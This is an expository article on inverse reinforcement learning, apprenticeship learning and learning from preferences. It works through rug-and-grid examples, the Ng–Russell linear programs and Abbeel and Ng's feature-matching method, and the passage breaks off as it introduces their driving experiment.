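# Inferring human goals from demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning, apprenticeship learning and their comparison with learning from preferences

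## Inferring a goal from what a person does or prefers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a person's goal from a record of what the person does. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the goal as a numerical reward, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as it can. IRL reverses this by starting with the behaviour and inferring the reward. Methods that learn from preferences also infer the reward, but they do so by showing a person two pieces of behaviour, or two answers, and recording which one the person thinks is better. Researchers use both approaches when they want a machine to pursue a goal that nobody has managed to write down. A recurring difficulty in the field is that a machine can copy what a person does without learning the person's goal.

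### Why not just write the goal down?

Driving is the standard example. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists several factors a driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. A reward function must give each of these an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could specify the weights. The goal is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but it must be given to a learning program as a function of positions and speeds. In practice, they report, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the machine does roughly what they want.

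Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how well that works. They calculated the total that each of nine published driving rewards gives to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and to a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven gave the car that crashed the higher total, which will happen whenever the reward for half a trip's progress exceeds the penalty for the collision. They also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would come out equal. For all nine rewards, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one reward came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply. Eight research teams told them how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

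Some of the trouble comes from rewarding the habits of good driving instead of its results. For example, a sensible-looking penalty for changing lanes also penalizes a car that rightly changes lanes because a pedestrian did something erratic.

### A task as states, actions and rewards

A smaller task makes the terms easier to define. A person in muddy shoes wants to cross a living room to the door, and a pale rug lies in the way. If we divide the floor into squares, the straight path takes four moves, and the second and third land on the rug. The path around the rug takes six moves and touches only floorboards.

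Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are the squares and its actions are steps in the four directions. Transition probabilities give the chance of ending up on each square after a step. In this room every step succeeds, but on a polished floor the person would sometimes slide. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each square. The door, where the walk ends, might get 10, each rug square −2 and every other square 0. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a reward one move away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two moves away by 0.81. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current square and the step taken, not on the route so far.

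A policy, π, is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value is the discounted total of reward that it collects on average from a starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = E\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right]$$

That comes to 10 × 0.9⁴ − 2 × (0.9² + 0.9³), or about 3.48, for the straight walk and 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.31, for the detour, so a person with this reward should take the detour. If the rug penalty were 0.5 instead of 2, the straight walk would come to about 5.79 and be the better choice. The two routes are equally good at a penalty of about 0.81.

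Reinforcement learning finds a policy from a given reward R, whereas an observer doing IRL sees the detour and tries to infer R. Any penalty above 0.81 would produce the same walk, which means that many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

### Copying, inferring and asking

A machine that has to cross the room without a reward can copy the person's actions. This method, called behavioural cloning, pairs each square the person stood on with the step they took from it and uses the pairs as labelled examples for ordinary supervised learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a machine that learns from a driver's routes through a city to turn right at a particular intersection. Cloning takes little computation and neither uses nor infers a reward, but small errors can lead the machine to squares the person never visited, where it has nothing to copy.

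In IRL, the machine infers the reward behind a person's actions and then works out its own policy from that reward. The argument for this extra step is that a reward should still apply after changes that ruin a policy. If the rug is moved to the other side of the room, a cloned policy will still detour around the bare floor where it used to be, while a machine that has the reward can plan a new path. Abbeel and Ng note that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that even a small change in how reliably actions work can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward unchanged. The drawback of IRL is the computation it requires, since most algorithms repeatedly guess a reward, find the policy that suits it, compare that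 policy with the person's behaviour and adjust the guess.

The remaining option is to show the person two walks across the room and ask which is better. People find it hard to score whole stretches of behaviour consistently, as Knox and colleagues observe, but saying which of two is better is sometimes easy. The person also doesn't need to be good at the task. Researchers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts reward.

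### The Boltzmann-rational model

IRL and learning from comparisons both need an assumption about how a person's goal affects their choices. The simplest is that people always choose the best option available. Under that assumption, a single muddy walk across the rug would prove that the penalty is below 0.81, even if the person was distracted by a phone call.

Most methods therefore use something softer. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, but may choose any of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build their account of reward learning on this model. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing option c from a set C is

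$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here r(c) is the total reward of the option and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. If the two walks, worth 5.31 and 3.48, are the only options, the person goes round the rug 86% of the time when β = 1 and 99.6% of the time when β = 3. Many methods apply the same formula one step at a time, replacing r(c) with the action value Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on.

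The machine can use this formula to treat a person's choices as evidence about their rug penalty. Suppose it considers only two penalties, 2 and 0.5, and starts out thinking them equally likely. With β = 1, a person whose penalty is 2 goes round the rug 86% of the time, and a person whose penalty is 0.5 goes round it 38% of the time. One observed detour raises the probability of the higher penalty from 50% to 69%, and three raise it to 92%. A single walk across the rug would then lower that probability without ruling out either penalty.

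Demonstrations and comparisons fit the same formula but use different sets C. In a comparison, C holds the two walks the person saw, while in a demonstration it holds every walk the person could have taken. Jeon and colleagues work through a grid with a rug and a goal, much like the living room. When both paths in a comparison end at the goal, the person's answer can rule out rewards that make walking on the rug good, but it can't show whether the person wants to reach the goal. A demonstration can show that too, because the alternatives include paths that never reach the goal. This extra information depends on a guess about which walks the person was choosing from, since nobody lists them, and a wrong guess can make the inferred reward wrong.

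Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula for a person who settles for good enough. Among all patterns of choice that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy, which means that it builds in the fewest further assumptions. Economists derive the same formula from dynamic discrete choice models. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the person's reward in these models includes random terms that the observer cannot see, and that the Boltzmann formula results if those terms follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Both derivations justify the formula by its convenience and neatness, and neither is evidence that people actually choose this way.

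### Where the question came from

Economists observe workers choosing between job offers and infer the preferences that would explain their choices. The idea goes back further. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from what they buy, an approach now known as revealed preference. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a linear control system is optimal.

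Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the question in machine learning in July 1998, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. One of his motives was scientific. People and animals act as if they were pursuing a goal, but that goal is hard to specify by hand, and Arora and Doshi credit Russell with suggesting IRL as a source of computational models of such behaviour. His other motive was to build machines that could learn a task by inferring a demonstrator's reward. Two years later, Russell and Andrew Ng named both uses again in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave the field its first algorithms.

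A biologist who wants to know what a foraging animal is trying to achieve needs the reward itself, but an engineer who wants a machine to cross a room without getting mud on the rug might not care what reward the machine has inferred, as long as it does this well.

### Three standards of success

At a minimum, the machine should match the person's behaviour, visiting the same squares about as often as the person did.

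Another measure is how well the machine scores on the person's own reward, whatever path it takes. This can easily differ from how closely the machine matches the person's behaviour. If the person always walks round the rug on the right and the machine goes round it on the left, their behaviour differs, but in a symmetrical room the value is the same. If the person sometimes stumbles on to the rug, an exact copy will stumble too, while a machine that scores well on the person's reward could do better than the person.

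The most demanding standard is to recover the reward well enough to use it in new situations. Suppose the machine infers a rug penalty of 1 when the person's is 2. In the original room both penalties favour the detour, so the machine's behaviour is correct and doesn't reveal the error. Then someone moves a sofa, and the detour grows from six moves to eight. The detour is still better under the person's reward, 4.30 to 3.48, but the machine's reward now favours the straight walk, 5.02 to 4.30, so the machine tracks mud across the rug.

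Arora and Doshi advise against judging a method by comparing the learned reward with the true one number by number, because multiplying every reward by the same positive factor changes the numbers but not the decisions. Counting the states in which two policies agree is not much better, since one wrong action in the wrong place can spoil the whole task. Arora and Doshi prefer to measure the gap in value between the person's policy and the learned one, scoring both by the person's true reward. This gap measures performance, but researchers can calculate it only in experiments where they already know the true reward, and the result covers only the rooms in which they run the test.

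A machine can do well by a person's reward without recovering that reward. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, and state that it may never find that reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a machine that watches someone who is still learning a task, and whose average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. The machine can do well by that person's reward with almost no inference, just by assuming that whatever the person did last is the best thing to do. But they prove that for any method of estimating the reward, there is some learner of this kind for whom the average error never shrinks to zero.

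They get a better result for people who are Boltzmann-rational and whose own estimates of the reward improve over time, because such people keep making mistakes at a rate that depends on how much the options differ in value. If someone always goes round the rug, the machine can infer only that the detour is better, but if they go round 86 times in 100, it can also infer by how much. With β = 1, the logarithm of the odds gives a difference in value of about 1.8, which is correct for the living room. But the machine has to know β beforehand, because a person with half the β and rewards twice as large would behave in exactly the same way.

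## The first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, on a grid

Ng and Russell begin *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* with an observer who knows the states, the actions, the discount factor and how likely each action is to lead to each state, but not the reward. The observer also knows what the person does in every state, even states the person would hardly ever reach, and assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Many rewards are still possible, so the algorithms choose one by a rule of thumb.

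### When is a policy optimal?

Imagine two rooms, A and B. From either room, one action leads to A and the other leads to B. A person always goes to B and stays there. The unknown reward consists of two numbers, R(A) and R(B).

The general theorem needs some notation. There are N states, and R is a column of N numbers, one for each state. The label a₁ stands for the action the person takes. A person may of course do different things in different states, but we can relabel the actions state by state so that the person's choice always has the name a₁. P_{a₁} is a table with N rows and N columns, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a₁ leads from state i to state j. P_a is the same table for some other action a, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The policy that always takes a₁ is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

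$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

The sign ⪰ means that every entry in the resulting column is at least zero. With k actions, this gives N × (k − 1) inequalities, one for each pair of a state and an action the person did not choose there.

The proof uses two equations named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. One gives the value of a state under the person's policy, which is the reward there plus the discounted average value of wherever the person goes next. For all the states at once, that is V = R + γP_{a₁}V, and solving for V gives

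$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_{a₁} + γ²P_{a₁}² + …, so its entry in row i and column j is the discounted number of visits to state j by a person who starts in state i. Multiplying the inverse by R adds up the rewards from those visits.

Bellman's other equation gives the test for optimality. A policy is optimal exactly when no state offers an action that would do better than the policy's own:

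$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{sa_1}(s')\,V(s') \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\,V(s')$$

Here P_{sa}(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The person receives R(s) whichever action they take, so it cancels, as Oh points out in a short proof in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The positive factor γ cancels too. This leaves P_{a₁}V ⪰ P_aV, and substituting the formula for V gives the theorem.

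In the two rooms, the tables are

$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A person who starts in B stays there and collects R(B) forever, so V(B) = R(B)/(1 − γ). A person who starts in A collects R(A) once and then moves to B, so V(A) = R(A) + γR(B)/(1 − γ). Both rows of the theorem require V(B) − V(A) to be at least zero, and that difference equals R(B) − R(A), so the theorem reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). The observer learns that the person likes B at least as much as A, but not how much more, since rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy the inequality and so do −100 and 7.

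### Why a reward of zero always passes

Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit. If R is zero everywhere, the left side of the theorem's inequality is zero for any behaviour in any task. A person with this reward has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behaviour is optimal.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same goes for any constant reward, and more generally that adding a constant to every state's reward never changes which policies are optimal. This holds when the process never ends, but if a walk ends at the door, an extra point for every step would reward the person for taking longer to get there.

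Requiring the person's policy to be the only optimal one removes the zero reward but leaves rewards arbitrarily close to it, as Vaidyanath notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper. The requirement turns ⪰ into a strict inequality, so in the two rooms R(B) must be greater than R(A). Setting R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 0.001 satisfies this, and so does lowering R(B) to 0.000001. In general, if some reward makes a policy uniquely optimal, then a billionth of that reward does too.

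No better test of the behaviour could solve this, because a person with no preferences might act exactly like a person who prefers B. Amin and Singh conclude that any method guaranteed to recognize indifference would misjudge some people who do have a goal. They do not require their own methods to recognize indifference.

Some behaviour is optimal only under a trivial reward, one that is equal in every state. Suppose the two actions are "stay" and "switch rooms", and a person paces between rooms A and B for ever. Switching is optimal in A only if V(B) ≥ V(A), and in B only if V(A) ≥ V(B). The two values must therefore be equal, which forces R(A) = R(B). The person may enjoy walking, but a reward that depends only on the room can't express that. Ng and Russell leave actions out of the reward to keep the mathematics simple, and Vaidyanath describes adding them as easy.

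Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the inequalities geometrically and describe a case in which only a reward of zero fits. Strictly speaking, this case can't occur, because constant rewards always fit. Pacing between the rooms comes closest to it.

### Choosing one reward with a linear program

Ng and Russell add two preferences to the theorem. They prefer rewards under which the person's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and they prefer small rewards, ideally zero in most states. The program is to maximize

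$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \ne a_1} \left[ \big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \right] - \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$$

while satisfying the theorem's inequalities and keeping every reward between −R_max and R_max. P_a(i) is row i of the table P_a. The bracket measures how much worse off the person would be if they took action a once in state i and then went back to their usual policy. (The exact loss is γ times the bracket, but a constant factor only changes the scale of λ.) The minimum picks out the best of the rejected actions. The last term adds up the absolute sizes of all the rewards and multiplies the total by λ, a number that the researcher chooses.

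Without the bound, the program would have no answer when λ is small, because doubling every reward doubles the margins. The bounded task is a linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are linear, and standard software solves it quickly.

In the two rooms, each state contributes R(B) − R(A), so with R_max = 1 the program maximizes

$$2\,\big(R(B) - R(A)\big) - \lambda\,\big(|R(A)| + |R(B)|\big)$$

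Raising R(B) from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the margins and λ to the penalty, as does lowering R(A) from 0 to −1. The program therefore returns R(A) = −1 and R(B) = 1 if λ is below 2, and zero for both if λ is above 2. If λ is exactly 2, these two solutions and all values in between give the same objective value.

The person's behaviour is the same in all these cases and shows that B is at least as good as A. The heuristic then sets the sizes of the rewards, since the 1 is the researcher's bound and the researcher's λ determines whether the answer is 1 or 0. Vaidyanath reports that the paper recommends a λ just below the threshold at which the reward becomes zero. That gives the simplest reward that still explains anything, but the threshold comes from the program and does not depend on how strongly the person prefers B.

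Other reasonable rules choose different rewards. Komanduru and Honorio require every margin to be at least 1 and then minimize the total size of the rewards. In the two rooms, this puts R(B) exactly 1 above R(A) but leaves open how that difference is divided between them. Another rule averages all the rewards that fit, treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, trace this starting assumption to earlier Bayesian work. They object that although it looks neutral, it makes some policies more likely than others before any observations.

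| Rule for choosing a reward | R(A) | R(B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program, λ below 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Linear program, λ above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Komanduru and Honorio | anywhere from −1 to 0 | R(A) + 1 | 1 |
| Average of all fitting rewards from −1 to 1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

### When the observer has to estimate the probabilities

In practice, the observer would estimate the tables P_a by watching what happens after each action. Komanduru and Honorio tested how this estimation affects the linear program. They generated 30 random tasks with five states and five actions and 30 more with seven of each, estimated the probabilities from samples, and computed a reward from the estimates. Then they checked whether the person's policy was optimal for that reward under the true probabilities.

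Their own method succeeded in almost all the tasks once it had enough samples. The program from 2000 did much worse and often returned a reward for which the person's policy was not optimal, probably because its constraints allow ties. A reward can satisfy them by making a rejected action as good as the person's action, and if the estimated probabilities are slightly wrong, the rejected action may actually be better. Requiring a margin of at least 1 leaves some room for error.

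The number of samples their method needs grows with the inverse square of β, a measure of how clearly the person's policy can beat the alternatives, so halving β quadruples the number. If the person's action can at best tie with another, no finite number is enough. However, they generated the tasks so that β was above zero, and used a discount factor of only 0.1, which gives future rewards almost no weight. The result shows that the original program is fragile in small artificial tasks, but it provides little evidence of how often the problem would arise in realistic ones.

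### Large state spaces

A table with one reward per state is impossible when the state is, say, a position and a speed, because there are infinitely many states. For these tasks, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of known features:

$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

The researcher chooses the d features φ_i in advance, and the algorithm finds the weights α_i. If V_i is the value that the person's policy would have with φ_i as the only reward, the policy's value under the full reward is α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d. The theorem's inequalities therefore remain linear in the unknown weights, so linear programming can still be used to find them.

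Two difficulties remain. There is now an inequality for each of infinitely many states, so the algorithm draws a large finite sample of states and checks only those. And it may be that no combination of the chosen features makes the person's policy optimal. If the person avoids a rug and none of the features mentions rugs, every choice of weights will violate some inequality. The algorithm therefore permits violations at a price. It replaces each margin x with

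$$p(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ 2x & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

so that a shortfall counts double, and maximizes the sum over the sampled states. Because p(x) is always the smaller of x and 2x, the task stays a linear program. The price of flexibility is that the person's policy may no longer be optimal for the reward that comes out.

### Learning from recorded walks

The third algorithm drops the assumption that the observer knows the whole policy. The observer has only a set of demonstrations that start from the same state s₀. The algorithm doesn't need the probability tables, but it does need a simulator that can run any policy and a reinforcement learning method that can find the best policy for any reward.

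It works by comparing the person with a growing list of rival policies. For each feature, it averages the discounted total over the person's recorded runs, and does the same for simulated runs of each rival. These averages are the feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng later tried to match directly. Multiplying them by the weights and adding up gives an estimated value for the person, V̂^{π*}(s₀), and for each rival, V̂^{π_j}(s₀). With k rivals on the list, the algorithm repeats these steps:

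1. Find the bounded weights that maximize the sum of p(V̂^{π*}(s₀) − V̂^{π_j}(s₀)) over all k rivals.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the resulting reward.
3. Add that policy to the list and start again.

The list begins with a random policy, and the loop ends when the researcher is satisfied with the reward.

The living room with the pale rug illustrates this. The person takes a six-move detour to the door, while the straight walk takes four moves and lands on the rug on its second and third. The features are "at the door" and "on the rug", and each weight is between −1 and 1. The detour has discounted totals of 0.531 for the door and 0 for the rug. Suppose the first rival takes the straight walk, which reaches the door sooner and has totals of 0.656 for the door and 1.539 for the rug.

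The person scores lower than this rival on both features. The weights that make the person look best are therefore −1 for the rug and −1 for the door, which gets the person's goal backwards. The best policy for that reward is to wander the floorboards and never leave, with totals of 0 and 0. Once the program adds this policy to its list, a negative door weight makes the person score worse than the wanderer, so the program settles on +1 for the door and −1 for the rug. The best policy for the new reward is the person's own detour. Adding it to the list changes nothing, because the person can't outscore a policy identical to their own.

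So the algorithm reproduces the person's walk after two corrections. But the person's actual rewards were 10 for the door and −2 for each rug square, so the door reward was five times as large in size, while the algorithm gives both weights the same size. Both are at the bound because nothing in the demonstrations favors smaller weights.

Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, calls the original algorithm for this case neither very practical nor efficient, but an important first step.

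### The three experiments

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on three small simulated tasks. Shaz-5 describes and repeats all three experiments in a public code repository, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*.

The first is a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where the run ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction. The observer knows these probabilities and the agent's policy and has to recover the reward. Shaz-5 trained an agent on the grid and obtained a reward that closely approximated the true one.

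The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* reproduces plots from the original paper. One shows the true reward, which is zero everywhere except in a single square. Others show the inferred reward becoming simpler as λ increases. The grid is a favourable test because the penalty on the size of the rewards favours simple rewards like the true one.

The second task is the "mountain car", a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous. The true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives, without discounting. The inferred reward can depend only on position and consists of 26 overlapping Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves with adjustable heights. Shaz-5 reports that the inferred reward captures the structure of the true reward.

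The last task is a continuous version of the grid, which tests the algorithm for recorded walks. The agent moves in a unit square, and each action takes it 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus noise. The true reward is 1 in the corner region where both coordinates are at least 0.8 and 0 everywhere else, and the run doesn't end when the agent gets there. Using two-dimensional Gaussian bumps as features, Shaz-5 found solutions that the repository calls reasonable.

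These three assessments include no error figures, so they are weak evidence of accuracy, but they suggest that the heuristics find sensible rewards in tasks with one simple goal.

Amin and Singh ran a harder test. They used 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the other 94 were worth 0. They gave the linear program the agent's complete policy in one maze. They tried 100 random mazes and ten values of λ, with 20 simulations each, and measured the largest error on any square. Even the best combination had an average error above 5, which is worse than the error of exactly 5 from guessing 5 for every square.

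This measure is harsh, since one bad square out of 100 can spoil the score, and it penalizes errors in the overall scale of the rewards, which behaviour can't reveal. But a program that found the big prize and missed all the small ones would have had an error of only 1, so overlooking small rewards doesn't fully explain the failure. They also found that the program returned zero for every square once λ reached about 1.

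### Does the reward carry over to new situations?

Ng and Russell justify recovering a reward by claiming that the reward, rather than the policy, is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. We can check each of these three properties against the evidence above.

On the grid, the reward is more "succinct" than the policy, because it needs only one non-zero number while the policy needs an action for each of the 25 squares. But a reward produces behaviour only when combined with the transition probabilities, and for four actions on 25 squares there are 2,500 of these, most of them zero. The reward is therefore the shorter description only when the machine already knows how its world works or can learn this by practice. Not all rewards that fit a given policy are short, and the λ penalty is used to favour those that are.

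An inferred reward is harder to call "robust" than the person's own goal. The goal stays the same when the floor is slippery, but Komanduru and Honorio's tests show that slight errors in the estimated probabilities can produce a reward that doesn't explain even the behaviour it was inferred from.

The claim that a reward is "transferable" matters most for whether a machine has learned a person's goal. It is plausible for the person's actual reward, but the algorithms return one of the many rewards that fit the person's behaviour. Suppose someone rearranges the furniture so that the detour takes twelve moves. With the door worth 10, a person will now cross the rug if their rug penalty is below about 2.43, and will still go round it if the penalty is higher. The person in the example, whose penalty is 2, crosses the rug, but the machine that inferred equal weights takes the detour. If the furniture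 blocks the detour completely, the person still crosses the rug and leaves, but the machine stays in the room for ever, because under its reward the penalties for two muddy squares add up to more than the door is worth.

Lazzati and Metelli argue that this is a general problem, citing several experiments in which methods that picked one fitting reward arbitrarily failed to generalize. A cautious alternative is to choose the policy with the best worst-case result over all the fitting rewards, but it can be too conservative and hard to compute. They favour a policy that does well on average over a bounded set of fitting rewards, and they prove that planning with the average reward of that set produces it. The average is a reasonable choice without other information, but it can be wrong about any particular person.

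Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the entire set of rewards that fit the behaviour instead of choosing one, so the observer at least knows what the behaviour leaves undecided. They prove a lower limit on the number of samples needed to estimate this set for tasks with a fixed number of steps, when the observer can try any action in any state. The limit grows with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task raises it eightfold.

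Watching the person somewhere else can answer those questions, but more data from the same room can't, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a small reward at another square, y, on one of the shortest paths. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent may make a detour to y, or settle for y when x is too far away, and its choice shows how much y is worth compared with x.

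When Amin and Singh let an algorithm choose which mazes to show the agent, the largest error fell from above 5 to about 0.27 after 25 mazes. With mazes chosen at random, it was still about 0.97. They used the same kind of linear program to pick a reward at the end, so the improvement came from the additional mazes, which had already ruled out most of the wrong rewards.

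## Five driving styles learned from two-minute demonstrations

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng avoided having to choose among the many rewards that fit the same behaviour. They aimed only for a learner that scores about as well as the expert on the expert's own reward, without having to find that reward. An "expert" is whoever gives the demonstration, including one in their study who tries to hit other cars.

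### Why matching the features is enough

Like Ng and Russell in large state spaces, Abbeel and Ng write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane, and w is a list of k unknown weights. The absolute sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, which fixes the scale. The value of a policy is then

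$$V(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\right] = w \cdot E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the expectation, leaving μ(π), the list of the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

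An approximate match is also good enough. If the feature expectations of the machine's policy, π̃, lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E \rVert_2 \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. The machine doesn't need the value of w.

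The guarantee covers only what the features describe. If the person in the living room always goes round the rug on the right to avoid waking a dog, and no feature represents the dog, the machine can match every feature and still wake the dog by going round on the left. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by at most e in any state, this adds at most 2e/(1 − γ) to the loss, or 20e when γ = 0.9.

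### The max-margin algorithm

To find a policy that matches the expert, Abbeel and Ng use much the same loop as Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded walks: choose weights, find the best policy for them, add it to the list of policies and repeat. They change the rules for choosing weights and for stopping. Each round picks the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert scores higher than every policy on the list by at least t, with t as large as possible. The loop stops once t is at most ε.

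Limiting the length of w turns the linear program from 2000 into a quadratic program. The same calculation trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here, the expert is one group and the policies on the list are the other.

In the living room, the algorithm compares the person's detour with the same policies as before, but the weights differ. Against the straight walk alone, the weights are −0.08 for the door and −1.00 for the rug, with a margin of 1.54. Adding the policy of wandering the floorboards changes the weights to 0.92 and −0.39 and reduces the margin to 0.49. The next policy is the person's own detour, so the margin drops to zero and the algorithm stops. In its final reward function, the reward for the door is about 2.3 times the penalty for a rug square, while for the person it is five times the penalty.

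When the loop stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert, but which one depends on the true reward weights. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to choose. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or a program can find the weighted average of their feature expectations that is closest to the expert's. With the second method, the machine picks one policy at random, using the weights in that average as probabilities, and follows it for the whole run.

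Such a mixture can match the expert on average but behave differently. For example, tossing a coin to choose between driving at 30 and 70 miles an hour gives the same average speed as driving at a steady 50. If the reward is linear in speed, the two are equally good. If we consider the steady driver safer, the reward needs another feature to reflect that.

Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version that needs no quadratic programming during its iterations. It keeps a single point, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. After each new policy, it moves the point along the line towards that policy's feature expectations, stopping where it is closest to the expert's. The vector from the point to the expert's feature expectations gives the next weights.

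### How many rounds and how many demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems that cover both versions. One says that the algorithm stops after at most

$$n = O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2 \epsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The other concerns the number of demonstrations, m, because in practice the expert's feature expectations are an average over recorded runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine's policy comes within ε of the expert's value if

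$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Neither formula contains the number of states. A huge task needs no more demonstrations than a small one with the same number of features.

With 15 features, as in the driving experiment, and with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 30/0.0025, or 12,000, and the logarithm is about 6.4. The theorem therefore requires about 77,000 demonstrations, while the driving experiment used one. With a single demonstration, the same formula guarantees only that the machine comes within about 139 of the expert's value, although the values of any two policies in this task differ by at most 10. The proof also allows about 52,000 rounds at this accuracy, while the experiment ran for 30.

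The theorem must hold for every task and every reward of this form, and it counts each demonstration as one sample, however long it lasts. Two minutes on a motorway contain many similar situations, which may be why a single run was enough. The theorem shows that the method works with enough data, but it gives almost no guidance on how much a driver should supply.

### The grid and its baselines

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where 30% of moves sent the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 regions and used one feature per region. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward of random size, and the expert followed the optimal policy for those rewards. When the expert's feature expectations were known exactly, the projection version of the algorithm converged slightly faster than the other version.

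They then varied the number of demonstrations and compared the algorithm with three simpler methods. One copied the expert's action in every square where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. Another chose actions at random in each region, in the proportions the expert had used across that region. The third always took the expert's most common action in the region.

The algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. Both region-wide rules did better than square-by-square copying when demonstrations were scarce, but they never matched the expert because one rule per region is too crude. When Abbeel and Ng told the algorithm which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

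The test suits the algorithm. The true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the algorithm's features, and the algorithm had a perfect planner that knew the transition probabilities, while the copier had to learn each of the 16,384 squares separately. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy on the algorithm's list, which can't be identified without knowing the true reward.

### The driving simulator

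In the simulator, the car travels along a three-lane highway at 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic. It can drive in any of the three lanes or off the road on either side. Because its speed is fixed, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five features record which of these five positions the car is in, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where a distance of zero means a collision.

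One of the two authors drove in each of five styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples per style:

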